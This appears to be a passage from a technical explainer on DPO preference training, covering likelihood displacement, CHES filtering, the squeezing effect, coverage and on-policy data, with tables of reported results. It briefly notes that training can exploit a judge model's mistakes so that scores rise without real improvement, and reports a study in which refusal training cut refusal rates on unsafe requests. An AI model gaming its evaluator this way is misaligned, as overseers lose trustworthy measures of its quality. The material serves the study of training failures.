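Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of at most about 2.2. The drop from 59% to 54% is large enough to stop the run. The win rates of the checkpoints at 20% and 30% are too close to tell apart, so the rule keeps the checkpoint at 20%, whose KL divergence is 9 nats lower. With only 256 prompts, the standard error of one win rate would be 3.1 points, and the rule could miss a moderate decline. Picking the best of several checkpoints also inflates its measured win rate, so its final score should come from new prompts.

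The judge should differ from the model that labelled the preference pairs. If they are the same, training that exploits the judge's mistakes will look like progress, and the win rate may never fall.

Once a run has located the peak, the divergence at the peak can serve as a rough ceiling for later runs with the same method, model and kind of data. If any of these changes, it is safer to find the peak again.

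The following records are enough to apply the rule and to investigate when something looks wrong:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| KL per response from the plain or exact-per-token estimator, with its standard error | The main measure of movement |
| KL per token and mean response length | Separates a change in wording from a change in length |
| The prompts with the highest divergence, and some of their responses | Finds large changes that the average hides |
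| Chosen and rejected log-ratios on held-out pairs, recorded separately | Shows whether a growing margin comes with a fall in both |
| Loss and implicit-reward accuracy | Detects bugs and failed runs, but does not rank checkpoints |
| Win rate against the reference model | Decides when to stop |

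## Pairs whose two responses are too similar

A DPO run can widen its margins while both responses in a pair become less likely. The loss contains only the difference between two log-ratios, so it is equally low whether the chosen response gains probability or merely loses less than the rejected one. Here are three states of one pair at β = 0.1:

| State | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
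|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response gains | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Both responses lose | −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must gain the probability that the chosen ones lose. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

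Earlier papers had suggested similar responses as a possible cause, along with small models, large datasets, long responses and the initial round of SFT. Razin and colleagues therefore began with a case simple enough to exclude most of the other possible causes.

### Training on a single word

They used prompts from a dataset called Persona, each of which gives a statement and asks the model to say in one token whether it agrees. They picked a chosen and a rejected token, ran one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens and then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts, and the second probability is the low point of the run, not necessarily its end. (A "variant" is the same word with a different capital letter or a leading space, which the model treats as a separate token.)

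| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of No; Yes and its variants |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
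| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure; Maybe, No and Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, but when their meanings were close, some of it went to the opposite answer. For example, a model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

The researchers found similar results with IPO and with base models without SFT. They used a single prompt with one-token answers, so dataset size and response length are not necessary causes. An 8-billion-parameter model surely has the capacity to fit one example.

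### Why "Yes" gains

To compute next-token probabilities, a language model first turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, the output embedding W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

For one-token responses, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) equals ⟨W_w − W_l, h⟩, because the rescaling term cancels. Training increases this quantity, so a small gradient step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, W_w in the direction h, and W_l in the direction −h. The analysis treats h as a directly trainable parameter, but in a real network h depends on weights that all texts share.

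Moving h along W_w − W_l changes the logit of every token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩. The logit rises most for tokens whose output embeddings align most with W_w − W_l, which may not include the chosen token. Subtracting W_l removes what the chosen and rejected tokens have in common. If those tokens are No and Never, it removes their shared negative meaning, so the remaining direction can point towards Yes.

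To see this in numbers, take an invented vocabulary of three tokens, with h = (−0.125, 0.875) and a step size of 0.01:

| Token | Output embedding | Logit before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−4, 4) | 4.00 → 4.01 | 0.705 → 0.650 |
| Never (rejected) | (−8, 0) | 1.00 → 0.67 | 0.035 → 0.023 |
| Yes | (4, 4) | 3.00 → 3.32 | 0.260 → 0.327 |

Here W_w − W_l is (4, 4). Its inner product is 32 with the output embedding of Yes, −32 with that of Never and 0 with that of No, so moving h does not change No's logit. The tiny rise in that logit comes from the change to No's own output embedding. The odds of No against Never rise from 20 to 28, which lowers the loss, but probability has moved from No to Yes.

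Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger the following sum is:

⟨W_w, W_l⟩ + Σ_z π(z|x) · ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩,

where z runs over all the other tokens. The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second measures how much the step helps other tokens, with more weight on those the model already considers likely. If h stays fixed and only the output embeddings change, the chosen token cannot lose probability, so the researchers doubt that the "squeezing effect", in which probability taken from a rejected response goes to text that was already likely, fully explains displacement.

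### From one token to the CHES score

For a longer response, the network computes a hidden embedding at every token position from the prompt and the tokens before it. If the two responses start with different tokens, the one-token analysis still applies to those tokens. The later positions add another effect, in which the chosen response tends to lose more probability when its hidden embeddings resemble those of the rejected response, and less when its own embeddings resemble one another.

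In the exact theorem, each comparison between two positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on how wrong the model's next-token predictions are at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in their models and datasets, and they simplified the expression by setting them all to 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

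CHES(y_w, y_l) = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w is the sum of the chosen response's hidden embeddings and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The first term is large when the two responses put the model into similar internal states. The second subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. If H_w = (3, 1) and H_l = (4, 0), the score is 12 − 10 = 2, which is a bad sign. If H_l = (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10, and the pair should be much safer.

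The DPO gradient also shows why CHES has this form. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). A small step on one pair changes log π(y_w|x) in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, so the chosen response loses probability when the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses this dependence on the inner product under the name "gradient entanglement". CHES is the same expression with the sign reversed and summed hidden embeddings in place of the gradients. It is a rougher measure but takes less compute, since it needs only a forward pass over the dataset.

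Length affects the raw score. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. The rejected response is often the longer of the two in pairs with high scores, and the chosen response is often longer in pairs with low scores. A filter that kept only pairs with low raw scores would therefore make length a better predictor of the label. The researchers filter with a length-normalised version of the score instead.

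### Interference between pairs

CHES scores each pair separately, but pairs also affect one another. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared a single gradient step on one pair with one on a whole dataset. With one pair, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost some, as intended. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability. With the whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability, which the researchers attribute partly to correlations in meaning between responses in different pairs.

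Their one-pair result is compatible with the one-word experiments, where the researchers followed entire runs and often picked similar tokens on purpose. Razin and colleagues also analysed several pairs of one-token responses and proved that a second pair can lower the probability of the first pair's chosen response, most obviously when the same token is chosen for one prompt and rejected for another. This can happen even when the two pairs share no tokens, so a dataset in which every pair has a low CHES score could still cause some displacement.

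### Ranking UltraFeedback pairs

To test the score on real data, the researchers computed it for every pair in UltraFeedback. They took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a model with DPO on each subset and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses, averaged over three runs.

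As the theory implies, subsets with higher scores had larger falls in chosen log-probability in each of the three models. The highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while the chosen responses in the lowest-scoring subset became more likely. The results were similar with IPO and on another preference dataset, AlpacaFarm.

Two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product between the last hidden embeddings of the two responses, did not predict displacement in the same test. Edit distance here is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, divided by length. An earlier paper had linked small edit distances to displacement in controlled settings. Training on subsets ranked by either measure mostly raised the log-probability of the chosen responses, with only a few small falls, whatever the percentile. Two responses can share few words and still produce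 similar hidden states in the model, and edit distance misses such pairs.

The test used the raw CHES score, so the high-scoring subsets also had longer rejected responses. It shows that CHES predicts displacement, but not how much of that prediction comes from length alone.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The practical danger is clearest in a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, who tried to make two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse unsafe requests more often. They built on-policy pairs in the usual way, using requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. They ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model picked the winner when both responses were of the same type.

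The models already refused most of the prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. The label on such a pair records a small difference between two refusals and gives no information about whether to refuse. DPO on these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

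These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained nothing that rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not a trade-off for some other improvement. Randomly labelling the pairs of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's labels were not the cause either.

The refusal rate also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals. A pair of refusals resembles the pair in which "No" is preferred over "Never". The two refusals share most of what the model needs in order to refuse, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, and compliant answers become more likely.

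The drop in refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% also requires little KL divergence, as little as 0.37 nats by the lower bound given earlier. The actual runs probably diverged more than this, but capping the KL divergence at several nats would not by itself have prevented the damage.

### Filtering the refusal pairs

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates above their starting values. Adding an SFT term to the loss and training on all the pairs also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. Above 15%, displacement returned and refusal rates fell.

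Most pairs that survived the filter had one refusal and one non-refusal. In this task, one could have picked out such pairs using the judge's labels instead of embeddings. CHES should be more useful when no obvious category separates a good response from a bad one.

A third remedy was to replace the responses. SORRY-Bench includes human-labelled responses from a range of models. When the researchers trained on pairs of these, the chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rates did not collapse. This supports the idea that the lack of contrast in the on-policy pairs caused the problem, rather than the prompts or DPO itself.

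DPO can still fail when the two responses contrast clearly. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Portuguese-language model from complying with harmful requests. One used on-policy pairs, with a good refusal as the chosen response and the model's own harmful answer as the rejected one. None reversed the behaviour. According to the report, this is because the margin compares two complete, given texts, while the model's behaviour in free generation depends heavily on the first token it generates.

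### Tests on chat data and newer models

The refusal filter worked on a narrow task in which most pairs were faulty, but the evidence is less favourable on general chat data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3 8B on the remaining pairs. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline answer. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

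| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO on the 90% kept by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| DPO on the 50% kept by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| DPO on all pairs with an added SFT term | 4.3% | 8.5% |

Filtering made the model worse, and the stricter filter did more harm. Some of this loss may come from having less data, because the comparison does not include runs with the same number of pairs removed at random. The description also does not mention length normalisation, and raw scores would have favoured pairs with longer chosen responses. The result still does not support CHES filtering as a routine step on chat data. Computing the scores for about 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes for training.

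Pang and colleagues also compared the gap between two responses' UltraFeedback ratings with the distance between the responses in a separate embedding model. The correlation was negative, so pairs with a larger rating gap tended to be closer in meaning. A small rating gap is therefore a poor proxy for similarity.

A measure that needs less compute is the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to the two responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* to set aside pairs with a small difference. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO without these pairs raised the length-controlled win rate only from 32.6% to 32.9%, and for some other starting models it did not help. They suggest that CHES might separate the pairs better but did not test it.

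They then used the discarded pairs with their own method, ComPO, which makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update, without computing the gradient of a preference loss. With just 100 of the discarded pairs, ComPO raised the win rate from 32.9% to 35.8%. In one pair they tracked, the chosen log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 while the rejected one fell from −47.41 to −47.52. Similar pairs can therefore contain useful information that DPO's gradient handles badly.

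Adding ComPO after DPO also improved two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. The gains were larger when the method sampled from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model and took smaller steps as the divergence rose. For Gemma 3, the length-controlled win rate was 38.3% after DPO, 40.0% with ComPO and 42.1% with the KL-based step size. These experiments measure answer quality, so they don't show directly how much displacement the method prevented.

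The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning with groups of sampled answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduces the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where GRPO training makes correct answers only marginally more likely, or less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools. It derives that the effect is worse when correct and incorrect responses have similar embeddings, or when the model assigns low probability to the incorrect responses.

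Another approach is to change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that any divergence in the objective must meet to resist displacement, but does not prove that meeting it is enough.

### When a falling likelihood does harm

In the summarisation runs described earlier, quality improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall in likelihood is necessary for improvement in the standard pipeline. Razin and colleagues draw a different lesson from the refusal experiment, where a fall accompanied the loss of the refusals that training was supposed to strengthen.

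Both findings can be true, and Razin and colleagues say that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following. Whether it is harmful depends on where the probability goes, and the size of the fall is not a reliable guide to that. In the one-word experiments, the largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, moved the probability to other spellings of Yes. Gemma's fall was much smaller, from 0.65 to 0.44, but it made the opposite answer more likely.

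A fall in the probability of a single long chosen response is only indirect evidence of harm, because that probability is so small that even a drop to zero frees almost none for other responses. The harm comes when a whole class of acceptable responses loses probability along with it. A prompt for a summary has many good answers, and probability can easily move from one to another. A maths problem has few correct solutions, so nearly any shift of probability away from them is harmful. This may be why several papers found that DPO lowered maths and reasoning scores.

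Theory is of limited help in predicting where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how any other response's probability changes, but the signs of its coefficients are hard to predict for general text. A theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) implies that the probability can move to responses outside the pair, especially ones that were already likely. In a model that refuses three quarters of unsafe requests, compliant answers already have a quarter of the probability, so they are an obvious place for it to go.

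Forcing up the likelihood of the chosen responses does not solve the problem either. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked likelihoods and win rates through training and found that the best models often had mid-range likelihoods, rather than the highest for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones.

It is easier to measure where the chosen responses' lost probability goes than to predict it. A practitioner can sample responses before and after training and compare the share that are refusals, correct answers or whatever else the pairs were meant to encourage. If that share holds steady or grows while the chosen log-probabilities fall, there is little reason to filter the data. If it shrinks, the pairs with the highest length-normalised CHES scores are a sensible place to look for the cause.

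## Responses that the model would rarely write itself

In the refusal experiment, the pairs were too alike, partly because one model had written both responses. Responses from people or other models usually provide more contrast, but these off-policy responses may be very improbable under the model being trained. Lowering the probability of an already improbable response can disturb the probabilities of many others. The loss also depends only on the responses in the dataset, so with off-policy pairs it does not constrain what the model itself writes.

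### Pushing down an improbable token

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls the first of these problems the squeezing effect and traces it to the softmax function. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.149 and 0.001, and training pushes down the last one. If p is that token's probability, the gradient of log p is 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −q with respect to the logit of another token with probability q. A step of size 1 against this gradient therefore lowers the last token's logit by 0.999 and raises each of the others by that token's probability, so the most likely token's logit rises the most, by 0.6, and the other two rise by 0.25 and 0.149.

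| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Multiplier before rescaling | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.6 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.149 | +0.149 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 4 (rejected) | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.37 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

In the first step, the probability of token 1 rises by 0.089, although token 4 started with a probability of only 0.001. Nearly all of the increase comes from tokens 2 and 3, which training was not meant to change. After three steps, the KL divergence from the starting distribution is 0.19 nats. Removing token 4 and keeping the other three in proportion would have produced a divergence of only 0.001 nats. If the same thing happened at each position of a 200-token response, the total divergence would be about 38 nats, almost all of it from unintended changes.

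A token's probability rises if its multiplier is above the average multiplier, weighted by the starting probabilities. In the first step that average is 1.59, and only token 1 exceeds it. If training pushes down token 1 instead, its multiplier is 0.67, which lowers the average to 0.90. The probabilities of the other three tokens then rise to 0.36, 0.19 and 0.0011. Pushing down a likely token therefore moves its probability to the other tokens. An unlikely token has almost no probability to lose, so pushing it down mainly moves probability from the other tokens to the likeliest one.

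Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the likeliest of the remaining tokens always gains. How the others change depends on the shape of the distribution. They illustrate this with a small 50-class classifier. When all the classes were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. When the classifier favoured classes 5 to 11, pushing down the likeliest, class 11, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42 instead, which had a probability of about 10^−5, made class 11 rise sharply, and even classes 6, 9 and 10 fell.

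When training lowers a token's log-probability, the gradient on the token's own logit grows in magnitude towards 1 as the probability approaches 0, whereas when training raises it, the gradient shrinks towards 0 as the probability approaches 1. In DPO, only the weight σ(−margin) eventually reduces the downward gradient on a rare token.

### Where the normalising terms cancel

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and at some positions this prevents squeezing. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits. As long as the two responses share the same prefix, they also share this term, so it drops out of the difference:

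log p(w) − log p(l) = z_w − z_l,

where w and l are the next tokens of the chosen and rejected responses and z_w and z_l are their logits. If the two tokens are the same, the gradient is zero. If they differ, a step raises one logit, lowers the other and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that token 3 in the example is the chosen one and token 4 the rejected one. A unit step then gives 0.48, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.0003. The chosen token more than doubles its probability, and tokens 1 and 2 keep the same odds against each other.

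After the first token that differs, the two responses have different prefixes, so their next tokens come from separate distributions. Each distribution has its own normalising term, and these terms no longer cancel. The later tokens of the rejected response therefore receive only the downward push, as in the table. When different models write the two responses, the wording often diverges within a few tokens, which exposes most of the rejected response to squeezing.

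This agrees with the paper's appendix, where Ren and Sutherland write that the upward push cancels the influence of the downward one when the contexts are identical, and that squeezing dominates when they are dissimilar. They leave a full analysis of how the two interact to future work. The cancellation also helps reconcile their account with that of Razin and colleagues, who found that changes to the output embeddings alone could not lower the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues analysed one-token responses, for which the two contexts are always identical.

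The squeezing affects the model's predictions after prefixes of the rejected response, which the model may rarely generate itself. This matters because the network uses the same parameters after every prefix, so changing its predictions after one prefix also changes them after others that it represents similarly.

### Where the probability went in trained models

To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen 1.5 models. Each run used 5,000 examples from either Anthropic's helpful-harmless data or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and of several texts that weren't in the training pairs, such as rephrasings by ChatGPT and random English sentences.

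Every kind of response tracked became less likely over the course of DPO, but the relative changes were as intended. The chosen responses lost probability more slowly than their rephrasings, and the rejected ones lost it faster than theirs. Rephrasings of chosen responses also lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, so the effect of training had generalised to similar text.

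The researchers then recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO. This was a larger and faster rise than SFT had achieved for the chosen responses themselves, which went from −130 to −90. Some of the rise under DPO could come from positions where the chosen token was itself the most likely, but the chosen responses as a whole were losing probability. Because the measurement follows the prefixes of the chosen responses, it also suggests that the effect spreads beyond the prefixes of the rejected ones.

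The most likely token at each position is not necessarily part of a good answer. It reflects what the model already favoured before DPO. The researchers suggest that increasingly peaked predictions could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

More SFT before DPO made the decline steeper. The researchers compared zero, one and ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, using the same learning rate for SFT and DPO. More SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, and in the small example each of these changes makes squeezing worse.

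### Raising the rejected responses before DPO

If squeezing comes from rejected responses that are too improbable, making them more probable before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by including the rejected responses in SFT along with the chosen ones. DPO then has to undo part of that training, but its gradient is strong enough to push the rejected responses back down.

Two copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model were trained on the helpful-harmless data, one with each kind of SFT, followed by identical DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to nearly 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the win rate of the model whose SFT included rejected responses.

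| Epochs of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

With the new method, the model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The probability of the most likely tokens rose less, and the probability of other responses fell more slowly, as expected if the explanation is correct. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so Claude's verdict after two epochs can't be distinguished from a tie. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which were less common with the new method, so it may understate the benefit. On the other hand, adding the rejected responses doubled the SFT data, which could account for some of the gain.

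Practitioners can estimate before training how unusual a dataset's rejected responses are for the reference model. DPO already computes the reference model's log-probability for each rejected response, which can be divided by the response's length and compared with the same figure for the model's own samples. No study here gives a threshold, so the comparison is most useful for ranking datasets or sources of responses.

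### Two kinds of coverage

Squeezing concerns what DPO does to text the model rarely writes. The other difficulty with off-policy pairs is that the policy π may end up writing text unlike anything in the pairs. Coverage then determines how much can be learned from the data about the policy's responses. Theorists measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses.

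Song and colleagues take μ to be the reference model and compare two conditions on the ratio of a policy's probability of writing a response to the reference model's. Global coverage requires that this ratio never exceed a single constant, C_glo, for any policy or response. For every response, there is a policy that writes it with probability 1, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Partial coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

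Suppose that a method has learned rewards with a mean squared error of ε, measured on the reference model's responses. The paper's theorems then limit how far the resulting policy falls short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective:

- For DPO under global coverage, the shortfall is at most a constant times C_glo·√ε.
- For RLHF with reward scores between −R′ and R′, it is at most a constant times C_part·√ε, where C_part is the bound for policies within 2R′/β nats of the reference model.

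C_part is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. The earlier example of a policy that fits the data well but has an infinite reverse KL proves this. A similar construction works for IPO.

Coverage matters because the average error gives little weight to rare responses. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, so the best policy is the reference model itself, and one response has a reference probability of 0.001. Now consider a policy that writes this response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. At β = 0.1, it predicts that the rare response will win 67% of its comparisons, instead of the true 50%. But if the reference model supplies both responses in each pair, only 0.2% of pairs contain the rare one, so the expected loss is only 0.0001 above its minimum of 0.693, even though the policy's KL divergence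 from the reference model is 2.8 nats.

Random labels could produce such a policy. Among 10,000 pairs, about 20 would contain the rare response, and it would win at least 13 of those by chance in roughly one dataset out of eight.

RLHF would make the same mistake if its reward model had learned the same small error, but the limit on the reward model's scores helps with much rarer responses. Suppose the reference model gives a 200-token response a probability of e^−139. For the policy to write it half the time at β = 0.1, its reward would have to be 13.9 higher than that of the other responses. DPO doesn't rule out a difference that large. A reward model with scores between −1 and 1 can multiply the odds by at most e^20, which leaves the response at about e^−119, so the RLHF policy would practically never write it.

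A language model gives every string some probability, so global coverage formally holds, but the guarantee is worthless when the constant is e^139 or more. The RLHF guarantee can also be weak, because a policy only 1 nat from the reference model could write one response 1% of the time even if the reference model gave that response a probability of e^−106. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the constant for partial coverage is reasonably small. They prove that partial coverage is sufficient for RLHF, but not that it is necessary, and their bound depends on keeping the reward scores within limits.

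They also note that their method, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, had a lower win rate than published results for PPO. Coverage may therefore explain only part of the difference between DPO and RLHF. They suggest that the difference may also arise because a separate reward model generalises better.

### Contradictory labels and a third response

Preference data can leave the probabilities of responses outside it undetermined even when no response is rare and there is no sampling noise. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two comparisons of the first and second responses, with opposite labels, and none involving the third.

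Suppose the reference model gives the first two responses equal probabilities. The DPO loss is then lowest, at log 2, for every policy that also gives them equal probabilities. One such policy writes each of them half the time, and another almost always writes the third response. If the reference model gives the third response a probability of 1%, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.01 nats for the first policy and 4.6 nats for the second, although both have the same loss.

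In linear algebra terms, the paper represents each pair by a vector with 1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others. The loss depends on the policy only through the dot products of these vectors with the vector of log-ratios. A change to the log-ratios therefore doesn't affect the loss if its dot product with every pair's vector is zero. Such changes make up the null space. Here the pairs' vectors are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Lowering the first two log-ratios by the same amount is in the null space, so probability can move from those two responses to the third without changing the loss.

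The third response would be unconstrained by the loss even without the contradiction, which gives the loss a finite minimum. It was equally unconstrained in the earlier example with a single comparison, as are the responses outside the pair for every prompt in a dataset with one pair per prompt.

### Do responses outside the data keep their probability?

The theorem of Pan and colleagues mentioned earlier supports the opposite conclusion, because under it a DPO step does not change the probability of a good response outside the data.

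The proof treats the log-ratio of each response, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], as independent of the others. A gradient step changes each log-ratio in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to it. If a response appears in no pair, this derivative is zero, so its log-ratio does not change.

This ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.3, the rejected one 0.1 and an unseen one 0.6. If a step raises the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1, the three probabilities sum to 1.022, and rescaling them reduces the unseen response's probability to 0.587. To a first approximation, this correction is zero only when the chosen and rejected responses are equally likely. It is negligible for long responses, whose probabilities are tiny, so the theorem would be nearly right for them if each response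 really had its own parameters.

No language model works like that. Two responses that begin with the same ten tokens have the same probabilities for those tokens, so changing one response changes the other. The network also transfers what it learns between texts that it represents similarly. A model with one parameter θ is enough to show the consequences. Let each response have a feature φ, and let the policy be proportional to π_ref·e^(θφ):

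| Response | Feature φ | Probability at θ = 0 | Probability at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Chosen | 1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Unseen | 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

DPO increases θ because this raises the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. Both become less likely, while the probability of the unseen response rises from 20% to 50%. If φ measures quality, the policy now more often gives an answer better than any in the data, but if φ measures length, it has learned to write answers even longer than the chosen ones.

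Song and colleagues construct an example of the favourable outcome, which requires the dataset to cover the features well, even if it doesn't contain the best response. They add that a response in the dataset with almost the same features could gain the probability instead of the best one. The policy would still be nearly optimal, because their example assumes that reward depends on those features.

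Ren and Sutherland's measurements also contradict a literal reading of the theorem. Rephrasings that never occurred in training became much less likely, while the sequence of most likely tokens gained probability. Pan and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the pairs should include good responses. This advice is still sound, because no term in the loss directly raises the probability of a response that is left out.

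They also show, in the same simplified setting, that including a response in the data raises its probability only if it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy predicts. If it wins fewer than predicted, training lowers its probability.

### Experiments with on-policy responses

When the policy generates the training responses itself, both difficulties should ease, because its rejected responses consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and the pairs show how good its current output is. Song and colleagues describe two studies that support this. By their account, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a contrastive loss combined with interactive training works best in practice. Tang and colleagues, they report, tested a range of explanations for the advantage of online methods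 and concluded that on-policy sampling was indispensable.

DPO and PPO differ in their loss as well as their data, so experiments that use only DPO and vary the share of on-policy responses are easier to interpret. Pan and colleagues ran such an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the SFT stage of Tülu 3. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and mixed on-policy responses into only the rejected side of the pairs, so none of the chosen responses came from the model. The table shows averages over three runs. GSM8K is a test of school maths problems.

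| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With good chosen responses, a 10% share of on-policy rejected responses raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.9 points. With poor chosen responses, the gain was only 1.9 points, so on-policy rejected responses did not make up for a lack of good examples. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain on either dataset. TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points in the runs with good chosen responses, so the improvement did not extend to every benchmark.

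We would expect this gain if rejected responses that the model is more likely to write reduce squeezing. But on-policy rejected responses also expose the model's own typical mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The researchers didn't report the KL divergence of these models, so we can't tell whether the on-policy pairs also reduced the drift.

If the best answers are ones that the model would rarely write, learning them necessarily increases KL divergence, wherever the rejected responses come from. A purely on-policy dataset avoids this increase mainly by leaving those answers out.

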